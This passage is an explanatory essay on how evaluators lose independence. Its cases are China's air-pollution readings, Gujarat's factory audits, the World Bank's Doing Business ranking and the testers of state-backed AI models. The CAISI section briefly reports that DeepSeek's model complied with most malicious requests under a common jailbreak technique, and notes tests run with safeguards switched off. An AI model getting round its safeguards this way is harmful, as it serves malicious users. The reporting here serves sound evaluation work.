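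Officials could lower a day's pollution reading through selective reporting, without inventing any numbers. The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 data. Suppose a station recorded 200 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre for 12 hours and 100 for the other 12, so the true daily average was 150. Staff could discard the 12 worst hours, blame faulty equipment, and report 100.

Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily concentrations for all 113 cities and looked for a jump in their distribution at the blue-sky limit. They tested concentrations rather than the index because the index formula changes slope at certain values, which can create a jump even in unmanipulated data. They found a significant excess of PM10 readings just under the limit in 61 cities, including Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. By chance, they would have expected to find this in about six. They found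 no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom prevented a city from recording a blue-sky day.

Some cities met their targets by temporarily closing factories, which does lower pollution. Closures would move more days below the limit, but no city controls its air precisely enough to produce a sharp break in the readings there. The test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, and Ghanem and Zhang could not say how much pollution the cities had hidden.

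### Sending the readings straight to the centre

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings of fine particles. They were usually higher than the official figures, and people began to doubt the government's data. The government responded with a national network that sends every station's readings to the centre in real time and publishes them hourly. Its software raises an alert when a station's readings differ from those of nearby stations. The network also requires 20 hours of data for a daily PM10 figure, so discarding the most polluted hours, as in the earlier example, would now lower the average only from 150 to 140.

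Before the switch, local environmental bureaus collected the data and submitted them without outside checks. The government bought new instruments for pollutants that cities had not reported before, but the cities kept the same equipment and method for PM10. A change in reported PM10 on the day of the switch is therefore unlikely to come from the instruments.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, collected the exact switching dates for 654 stations in 123 cities. They fitted separate lines to the readings before and after the switch, giving the nearest days the most weight, and measured the gap between the lines on the switching day. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch. They also estimated the earlier pollution from satellite images and weather records, and this estimate was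 24 micrograms, or 29%, higher than the cities had reported. Both results suggest that cities under-reported pollution, but the amount is less certain.

### Whether the air itself had changed

The government's deadlines for the two groups of cities fell on 1 January 2013 and 1 January 2014, in the most polluted season of the year. If the air had worsened at the same moment, honest readings would have jumped too. Greenstone and colleagues had several ways to check this:

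- Satellites measure how much sunlight particles in the air block, and no Chinese official handles the images. The economists found no jump in this measure at the switch.
- American consulates and the embassy ran their own monitors in five cities, and their readings did not jump either.
- Temperature, rain, humidity and wind did not change abruptly at the switch.
- Cities that switched on 1 January 2013 reported 24% to 32% more PM10 over the following year than nearby stations in cities that had not yet switched. Winter would have affected both groups.

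The consulate comparison is more convincing than an ordinary comparison of averages. Respiratory Therapy's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a study that found significant differences between local and American readings in the same five cities, but monitors on different streets can give different readings even if nobody manipulates the data. A gap caused by location would not suddenly change on the day one of the monitors was connected to a new network.

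Local officials could switch before the deadline, and might have picked a clean month to disguise the change. Doing so would have made the measured jump too small. Among the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the jump was 57 micrograms.

Readings for the other pollutants suggest that incentives drove the underreporting of PM10. PM10 determined the index on more than 90% of days, so officials had little to gain from understating the others. After the switch, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% and sulphur dioxide did not change significantly. The excess of PM10 readings just under the official limits also disappeared.

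The national average hides large differences between cities. Greenstone and colleagues could study 74 cities individually, since the others had gaps in their data. The jump was statistically significant in 33 of them and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12. For the 41 cities without a significant jump, the data do not clearly show underreporting. The economists found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, but no clear link with the share of local civil servants convicted of corruption.

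Ghanem and Zhang had found their clearest evidence in richer cities. Both results can be right. Their test measures confidence that a city altered readings close to the limit, which is worth doing only if the city is often close to it. A very polluted city may need to lower all its readings, and their test would miss that.

False readings harmed residents. Greenstone and colleagues calculate that living permanently with 35 micrograms more PM10 would shorten the average person's life by more than two years. Online searches for anti-pollution masks tripled immediately after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. The government also publicised the dangers of air pollution at that time, so the new readings may explain only part of these increases.

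### Cotton, water cannons and cleaner streets

Local officials could no longer edit the data, so some interfered with the air reaching the instruments. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton into monitors. Experts in Beijing noticed the abnormal readings, and a court jailed seven people (Caixin Global, *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings*, 2017). In December 2016, China's top court and prosecutors made such tampering a crime (Caixin Global, *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data*, 2017).

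The central government transferred data collection from city governments to outside operators in 2016, according to *Strategic capture* (2025). Tampering continued after the change. China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* (2018) reports that people in Linfen, a city in Shanxi province, interfered with six automatic stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018. It says the former head of the city's environmental bureau had ordered an official to find ways of improving the readings. The national monitoring centre noticed the abnormal data only after almost a year.

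Other cities sprayed water near the monitors to clear dust from the air. In November 2017, during smog, the city of Shaoyang sent two spraying trucks to its monitoring stations (Caixin Global, *What Bad Air Hunan Officials Use Mist Cannons to Fool Pollution Meters*, 2018). After a similar case in Xinyu, officials received warnings and demerit points that would affect their promotion, and the truck driver lost his job. The environment ministry admitted it lacked effective punishments, according to Caixin Global's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018).

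Cities could also lawfully clean the air only around the monitors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found from satellite data that pollution near the automatic monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away. HKUST's *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025) reports 121 documents from 72 cities that openly mention targeted measures near monitors, such as limits on coal and traffic. American cities have behaved similarly. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found that their air was worse on days when the monitors were known to be off.

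Cleaning the air around the monitors is gaming, but people nearby do breathe cleaner air. The effect is also small compared with the 35% jump. Although officials found ways around China's new network, it produced much better data than the old one.

Fraud also persists among environmental monitoring agencies. In September 2026 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, called it a serious problem and announced a campaign against it, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). A new environmental code, in force since 15 August, bans substituting samples and fabricating records. The campaign begins with self-inspections by the agencies, followed by spot checks.

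### Auditors whom the factories paid

An outside agency is not necessarily independent, as Gujarat's pollution audits show. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report by a private auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

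Many auditors seem to have measured nothing, judging by their prices. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480 at the time) on average for an audit, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. An auditor who wanted to be hired again had good reason to be lenient, and one who had already agreed on the result could save money by skipping the samples.

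With the state regulator, the four economists ran a two-year trial from 2009 on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
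3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The economists call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

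Near the end of the trial, the same colleges made unannounced visits to some of the plants under the old system. The economists could then compare auditors' reports with independent staff's findings in both groups. The table gives the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the economists' estimates.

| System | According to the auditors | According to the back-checks | Falsely reported as within the limit |
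|---|---|---|---|
| Old (plant chooses and pays) | 85% | 56% | 29% |
| New (all four parts) | 67% | 62% | 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For airborne particles from boilers, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one that passes without attracting attention.

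Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, so they could have run their filters only for the auditor. Some of the 29% might then be accurate readings taken while the filters were running. But plants under the new system also knew the audit dates, and their gap almost vanished.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system, when their income no longer depended on the plant, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not explain the improvement either. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system.

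### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

The dirtiest plants made the cuts, so the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. These plants probably made the cuts because the regulator punished them hardest. When its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, more than 70% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. Plants less than 50% over the limit faced such measures less than 10% of the time.

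The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The larger figure is defensible, because those plants had records of violations, which suggests the readings were genuine. But the evidence that reporting became more honest is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

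### Which part did the work

Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every plant under the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one alone. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no back-checks could keep the money and still invent readings. Back-checks would do less if plants could keep hiring lenient auditors, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

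Of the new system's parts, pay for accuracy has the best evidence for its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when pay for accuracy began. This comparison was not randomised. The researchers also reassigned auditors that year, and the number of firms taking part rose from 18 to 27, so new firms could explain some of the jump.

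The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors at plants under the old system reported more accurately if they had recently been back-checked at another client, presumably because they realised they might be checked again. Higher pay alone is the least likely explanation, since a firm that worked under both systems had the same extra income throughout but reported more honestly only under the new one.

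Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300 per plant, though their estimate of what the plants spent on cleaning up is incomplete.

### Limits on copying the Gujarat system

A back-check requires a measurement that a second person can repeat. Factory emissions vary from day to day, but a college technician can return within two weeks and use the same method at the same pipe. An accountant needs time to learn a company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that random assignments in finance should last longer than a year. Benchmarks are easier to repeat than emissions readings or financial audits if the checker has the model and the exact settings.

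Gujarat could also use colleges with no stake in the result as back-checkers. The colleges held a different class of licence and never audited the plants in the trial. In a small field, the auditors and back-checkers may know one another or want the same contracts. The economists warn that even in Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers might have begun to collude if the system had lasted more than two years.

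The main limit of a central fund is that it needs an honest administrator. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, and the regulator wanted accurate readings from private factories. A ministry that sponsors an AI model could not credibly run such a fund, because it gains from a high score.

The state regulator adopted part of the system in 2015. Its software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong. J-PAL does not mention back-checks or pay for accuracy among the changes. If Gujarat left them out, it dropped the only two parts for which the trial offers separate evidence.

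India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require auditors to be assigned at random, but leave their fees to later guidelines. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, notes that the official must give written reasons and get senior approval, but that nobody has to publish the audit reports. It adds that a government audit does not remove the suspicion of bias when the polluter is a government company.

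## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking and pressure on the evaluator

The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, had a conflict of interest similar to that of the Gujarat auditors, who were paid by the factories they measured. The governments it ranked in its yearly *Doing Business* report also own the Bank, supply its capital and buy its advice. In 2017 and 2019, Bank staff altered the data behind the ranking under pressure from managers. The 2017 change kept China from falling seven places.

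### What the Bank measured, and why governments cared

From 2003 to 2019, the World Bank's Doing Business report compared the rules that small and medium-sized companies face in different countries. By the last edition it ranked 190 economies on 41 indicators in ten topics, such as starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, according to an internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). Some indicators counted the steps, days or money a task took. Others were checklists of laws, such as a 0 to 12 index of lenders' and borrowers' legal rights. A team of about 60 people sent questionnaires to respondents in each country and turned the answers into roughly 490,000 data points a year.

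The Bank gave each country a score from 0 to 100 on each of ten topics and ranked countries by their average score. Many averages were close together, so a small change in score could move a country several places.

Governments had reason to care about the ranking because investors and aid officials read it. *Be Ready to Further Corporate Exploitation*, by the Oakland Institute, a campaign group hostile to the project, argues that the ranking influenced the flow of aid and promises of foreign investment. Some leaders made the rank itself a target. In 2012 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, ordered his government to raise the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

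The ranking was meant to make it easier to run a business, but a government could also climb by changing only what the Bank measured. To keep countries comparable, the Bank asked about a standard company in the largest business city, or in two cities for the most populous countries. A government that sped up permits only in those cities earned full credit. It could also gain points on a checklist by passing a law that banks and courts ignored. A critique in Asia Times describes countries adopting symbolic legal reforms to improve their position. Reforms made to improve a ranking could still be useful, since a faster permit office in Mumbai helps builders there.

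The Bank itself helped governments work towards the indicators. After the 2018 edition, its managers worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects meant to improve China's results, according to *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021). Lawyers at the American firm WilmerHale wrote the report after the Bank hired the firm in January 2021 to find out who had changed the data and why. They reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

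### How China stayed in 78th place

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive, told the lawyers that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the campaign had missed its goals. Chinese officials complained repeatedly to Jim Yong Kim, the Bank's president, that their country's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. Kim encouraged them to make reforms that would raise the rank under the existing method, and said he gave every government the same answer.

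On 11 October 2017 Kim's office received the final ranking, with China in 85th place. China's score had improved, but countries close to it had improved more. A team leader approved the report for printing on 16 October. The next day, Kim's aides met the team's managers to discuss how to raise China's position.

The aides first asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have lifted China to 70th, but Hong Kong had its own entry, in fifth place, and no other country's figures combined three cities. Georgieva took over the issue on 18 October and rejected this option for political reasons. She then asked for a simulation that used the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of their weighted average. That didn't work either, because the same rule would have raised other countries with two measured cities. The senior director responsible for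 the report advised her to publish the real numbers and explain them.

According to a team leader, Georgieva asked her adviser Simeon Djankov, one of the ranking's founders, to guide the report to publication. On 19 October a small group looked for data points that were open to reasonable doubt and that they could change without affecting other countries. They found a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, and no other country had one like it, so the team could give China more credit for it. They also changed figures for starting a business and paying taxes.

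The three changes raised China's score by 0.8 points, from 64.5, the corrected figure reported by Udayavani, to the published 65.3 given in Khusoko's *World Bank discontinues Ease of Doing Business report* (2021). That moved China up seven places. One extra point on the legal rights index would have accounted for more than half of the gain. That index and another, worth up to 8 points, made up one 20-point topic, so each point added 0.5 to a country's overall score.

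The senior director told Georgieva by email that he could "live with" the solution. The following weekend she went to a manager's home, for the first and only time, to collect a printed copy of the report, and thanked the manager for resolving the problem. The Bank published it on 31 October with China still in 78th place.

An outsider would have found these changes much harder to notice than the addition of Hong Kong, because evaluators routinely choose between two expert opinions on a law. The managers were wrong to make that choice after seeing the ranking, and only for the country whose rank they wanted to change.

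### The changes to the 2020 edition

By 2019 Djankov was running the department that produced the report. A draft list of the countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan off the top, saying that a country under such economic and social strain would not be a credible winner. A staff member went to Jordan and found that its data were correct. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead.

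Djankov also distrusted Azerbaijan's data because he suspected that its government had influenced the respondents. The team checked and confirmed most of the country's reforms, but he had three of them left out. He brought forward a change in how the Bank scored the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The change lowered other countries' scores too.

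| Country and edition | What staff changed | Published | Corrected | Who asked, according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Legal rights, starting a business, paying taxes | 78th | 85th | Kim's aides sought a change of method; Georgieva and Djankov, changes to the data |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | One more legal right; less time to comply with a new sales tax | 62nd, top improver | 63rd, not top improver | Djankov, who attributed the request to two regional managers |
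| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | Tax time, to match Saudi Arabia's similar system | 16th | 16th | Nobody; a side effect |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Three reforms left out | 34th | 28th, among the top ten improvers | Djankov |

Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reports the corrected lists of improvers, and GKToday's *World Bank’s updated Doing Business rankings* gives the Saudi ranks. The change moved Saudi Arabia only one place in the main ranking, but first place on the list of improvers was valuable in itself.

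Djankov justified leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms by citing an unwritten rule against counting reforms that rest on tainted evidence. The Bank had once applied this rule to Uzbekistan, and it can be sound practice. But his own staff had checked the Azerbaijani data, and he knew which country the new scoring method would hurt when he rushed it through. Machen and colleagues found no sign that the president's office or any board member took part in the 2020 changes.

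### What the accused said, and what the IMF decided

Georgieva was managing director of the IMF when the Bank released the lawyers' findings on 16 September 2021. That day she said in a statement that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role (IMF, 2021). She had told the lawyers that she did not ask Djankov to get involved and could not recall why she had collected the report from the manager's home.

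Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it, but he also thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. The lawyers found no evidence that he directly ordered improper changes, though they presumed that his aides were acting for him. Djankov denied any role in the 2018 edition and said he had been in London for most of the period, but building records showed him at the Bank's offices in Washington. He had also replied "Excellent work" to an email listing the three changes, though he said he did not remember this. He defended the Azerbaijan decision as correct. The two regional managers denied asking for Jordan's removal.

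The IMF's board, whose 24 directors represent its member governments, declared its full confidence in Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva on 11 October 2021, at its eighth meeting on the matter (MercoPress, *IMF Board reaffirms full confidence in Managing Director Georgieva Kristalina*, 2021). Its review of the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (Kurtenbach, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, 2021). The same day, US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told Georgieva that without further direct evidence there was no basis for a change of leadership (US Treasury, *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen's Call with IMF Managing Director*, 2021).

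The IMF board's finding and the lawyers' report conflict less than they appear to. The board decided whether the proof against Georgieva was conclusive, and did not defend the data. Emails, meetings and the visit to the manager's home show that she worked on China's rank. The claim that she prompted the changes to the three data points depends on other people's accounts, and the lawyers quote no message in which she orders those changes. Some evidence may also be missing, because the Bank wipes employees' phones when they leave or change devices. The IMF's directors also had an interest in the outcome, since they answer to many of the same governments that own the Bank.

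### Owners, customers and frightened staff

China was a shareholder whose support the Bank needed, and Saudi Arabia was an important customer for its advice. The lawyers said that nothing in their review implied improper conduct by Chinese or other officials. Governments were entitled to complain about their ranks, and often did. But the Bank's leaders knew they might lose a government's support or business over a complaint, so complaints could put pressure on them even without a threat.

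The vast majority of the employees interviewed raised the conflict of interest created by the paid advisory contracts. A government that buys advice on improving its ranking expects to rise, which gives the Bank a reason to show that its advice worked. In January 2019 Djankov gave a speech in Saudi Arabia predicting large gains from the Bank's help, so a high score for the country would also support his prediction. An AI testing body that sold consulting to the ministry whose model it scored would face the same conflict.

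The staff who entered the data had little protection. The World Bank's auditors interviewed 15 team members, of whom nine said that managers had pressed them to manipulate data and eight said that they had done it. Staff told the lawyers that Djankov was a bully who held back promotions from people who questioned him. He had also told a team meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would learn of any complaint. Some short-term consultants would have lost the right to live in the United States if the Bank had not renewed their contracts. In April 2020, anonymous comments in a staff survey prompted the acting chief economist to ask the team to come forward. The team reported the changes to senior managers only in June, after Djankov had left.

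The Bank's internal checks required three people in turn to approve each country's data on each topic. The auditors counted 112 changes that staff made after the Bank-wide review of the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions. Nine were irregular, lacking a properly documented reason, and five of those nine had gone through all three approvals. This type of review catches careless mistakes, but it is much weaker when the reviewers' superiors order a change to the data.

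Paul Romer, the former chief economist responsible for the 2017 edition, wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events had justified his worry that the rankings were easy to manipulate. The Bank first admitted irregularities in August 2020 and corrected the ranks that December. It cancelled the report on 16 September 2021.

### Business Ready, the replacement

The World Bank published the first edition of Business Ready in 2024, covering 50 economies. The second, dated 29 December 2025, covered 101. The third is due by the end of 2026 and will cover 164, according to the Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025). In October 2026 the Bank announced that it had finished surveying firms in all 164, but it had not published the report by early December.

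Under the new rules, described in the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, three to five private-sector experts in each country answer each questionnaire, or as few as two in the smallest countries, and the Bank scores the median answer. Governments may fill in the same questionnaires, but the Bank uses their answers only as a check. It also surveys firms (58,000 for the 2025 edition), so a law that exists only on paper should count for less than before. The Bank publishes the detailed data with tools for recalculating every result. It restricts who can edit the data, logs the edits and documents its procedures. It scores countries on three broad areas and ten topics and sorts them into fifths, but gives no overall score.

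The Bank has made an overall ranking harder to produce, but governments can still pick a flattering number. AzRanking's *World Bank’s Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan’s financial services* advertises that Azerbaijan came first of 101 in financial services. The country was in the top fifth for between four and six topics, but for none of the three broad areas. Anyone can also average the three area scores into an overall score, as the Bank does in its own charts.

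Much of the criticism concerns what the Bank rewards. In a 2023 debate printed in the Bretton Woods Project's *The B-Ready Project* (2023), a speaker for organised labour called the new treatment of workers' rights "label washing" and said the method was obscure. The trade union report *From Doing Business to B-Ready* argues that the Bank is still pushing governments to deregulate labour. The Bank answers that it now awards separate points for benefits to society and bases many of its labour indicators on international standards. It has released the data since that debate, which weakens the charge of obscurity. Readers can recalculate a score exactly, but they may still object to the policies it favours.

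The conflict of interest between rating countries and advising them also remains in part. The lawyers had recommended shielding the ranking's producers from work for clients, but the department that produces Business Ready also produces studies of cities within individual countries for clients who request them. The World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025) allows managers to move staff between the two projects when both agree. The Bank also says that Business Ready should support its advisory services.

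### Which rules would have stopped the 2018 change

The most useful rule is that, in the global report, only the experts can change their answers. This would have blocked the method used in 2017, when a few team leaders unlocked the tables and entered new values themselves. They would have had to choose different experts or persuade the existing ones. Persuading one expert can change the median less when there are more experts. If three experts say that registering a company takes 20, 28 and 35 days, and the third changes the answer to 20, the median falls from 28 to 20. With five answers of 20, 22, 28, 30 and 35, changing the 35 to 20 lowers the median only to 22. Staff still contact experts again when their answers diverge widely, and experts did disagree about the Chinese law on secured loans, so a determined manager could still put pressure on the follow-up calls.

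Managers considered including Hong Kong in China's figures, or adding a special rule for countries with two cities, but dropped both methods. An outsider repeating the calculation with the public data and tools would have noticed either one. The outsider would not have noticed the method managers used, which was to alter the data, because the correct formula applied to the altered data still puts China 78th. To find the alteration, an outsider would need the experts' original answers.

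Sorting the 190 countries into fifths would have removed most of the reward for moving China from 85th to 78th, because both places fall in the third group of 38, which runs from 77 to 114. But countries near a boundary would still have an incentive to seek a higher rank. Adding Hong Kong's data to China's would have moved China to 70th and into the second group.

A log of edits to the Doing Business data would have recorded who unlocked the tables, but not who told them to. The Doing Business team already knew both but had no one they could safely tell. Ethics staff are of limited use when the request comes from the office of the president or chief executive. Ignoring the answers governments submitted would have made no difference, because Chinese officials complained directly to the Bank's leaders.

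Two other proposals would have helped more. After the audit, the Bank planned to send late changes to everyone who had reviewed the draft, at least two weeks before publication. The 2017 changes came 12 days before publication, so they would have broken that rule. The lawyers suggested keeping the rankings inside the team until the report was final, so Kim's aides would not have seen the draft ranking of 85th while it could still be changed. Whether Business Ready follows either practice is unconfirmed.

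The lawyers also recommended routine outside audits, which the Bank does not list among Business Ready's main integrity safeguards. An auditor with access to the original answers could have caught the three changes, but the timing of the audit would have mattered just as much. The Bank corrected China's rank in December 2020, more than two years after the negotiations over the Bank's capital ended in April 2018.

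## What an independent evaluator of state-backed models would need

Few of the organisations that now test state-backed models are independent in who appoints them, who pays them, which tests they run and what they publish. Those that come closest are independent mainly when they test other countries' models.

### Who tests state-backed models now

Artificial Analysis, the private company whose index was worth 25 points in South Korea's August round, picks its own tests, runs them itself and publishes the results. By August 2026 it had tested more than 500 models, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. Its weak point is that developers may pay it while it ranks their models. Artificial Analysis sells businesses market intelligence, advice and custom benchmarking. AI companies that want private benchmarking are one of its two main groups of customers, according to Summify's summary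 of an interview with the founders. Two of its early investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, went to work in 2025 for Meta, which has models on the index.

Nobody has shown that a customer or investor changed a score, and a company that sells trusted data has a strong reason to prevent it. But a ministry that uses the index to judge competing teams should ask which of them are also the company's clients.

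Academic projects have fewer commercial ties. The MathArena researchers at ETH Zurich chose their own tests and did not need permission to publish their criticism of K2 Think. But they had no duty to check the model, and no one guarantees them the money or time to check the next one. ETH Zurich is a federal university that helped build Apertus, the Swiss national model, so they would have a conflict of interest if they evaluated it.

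In South Korea, the science ministry's agencies ran the confidential test and managed the judges, and the ministry decided when to publish the scores. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more expertise than most testers, but it sits in the same government department as the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer rightly counts such links as a source of influence, but they would make it harder for the institute to tell the prime minister that a British model had failed.

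| Evaluator | Who appoints its head | Who pays | Who picks the tests | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Its owners | Business customers, including AI developers | The company | The company |
| MathArena | A Swiss federal university | University and research funds | The researchers | The researchers |
| South Korea's ministry agencies | The government | The government | The ministry and its agencies | The ministry |
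| UK AISI | The government | The government | The institute | The institute, within its agreements with developers |
| US testing centre | The government | Congress | The centre | The government, which reportedly halted reports in June 2026 |

### The American centre that tests Chinese models

The US testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. President Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. These models come from companies, so most are not state-backed in the sense used here. But the American government has an incentive to understate their results, because a government can widen its country's lead by scoring a rival's models too low as well as by scoring its own too high.

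In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model won on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks. When testers used a common technique for bypassing a model's rules, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

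Whether the secretary's statement holds depends on which model is the baseline. That December, CAISI published a table with its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. In that table, DeepSeek V3.1 beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on six of eight tests. Both are open models, so gpt-oss is the closer comparison for a buyer who wants to run a model on its own machines. On a mathematics test in the same table, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 and OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 scored 91.8.

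The developer Eric Hartford attacked the September report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, pointing out that it contains no evidence of malicious code, hidden backdoors or stolen data. This is a fair criticism of the secretary's language about danger, but it does not rebut the finding that DeepSeek's models were easier to trick.

CAISI's later methods were better than most sponsors'. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to its benchmarks in advance and used the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to show that it was running the model correctly. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, and the last column shows each test's weight if all five subject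 areas count equally, as in CAISI's method.

| Area | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | −14 | 20% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | −17 | 20% |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | −16 | 10% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | −5 | 10% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | +2 | 10% |
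| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | −1 | 10% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | +5 | 6.7% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | +1 | 6.7% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | +2 | 6.7% |

On the last six tests, the two models are level on average. DeepSeek's deficit comes from the cybersecurity test, ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and, to a small extent, SWE-Bench Verified. The three tests with large gaps are a third of the list but carry half of the weight, so DeepSeek is 4.8 points behind in a plain average and 7.7 behind under CAISI's weights. Weighting each area equally is defensible, but it affects the result here, as the averaging method did for K2 Think.

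CAISI does not actually publish a weighted average. It uses item response theory, a method from school testing, which gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI uses all the results to estimate each model's ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus would succeed about 76% of the time. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful for DeepSeek because it matches Opus in mathematics but trails it badly in cybersecurity.

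DeepSeek may have trained on material close to the public tests, which would raise its scores on them but not on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests CAISI describes as held out. But the three mathematics tests could hardly have shown a gap, because both models score above 90 on all of them. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so outsiders can't judge whether it happens to suit American models. The ARC-AGI-2 result is more persuasive because an outside foundation wrote that test. The cybersecurity result is weaker because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks.

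CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is some evidence that it is not trying to mark Chinese models down. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a special prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which the model's scores would have been 5–10% lower. CAISI also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release and found that no publicly available attack could hijack it.

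One setting in that report favoured the American models. CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of three of them that the public can't use, with some safeguards switched off so that they would refuse fewer tasks. CAISI disclosed the setting, and it makes sense for measuring danger, but a buyer who compares the scores would overrate what the American companies sell.

### Who controls what the centre publishes

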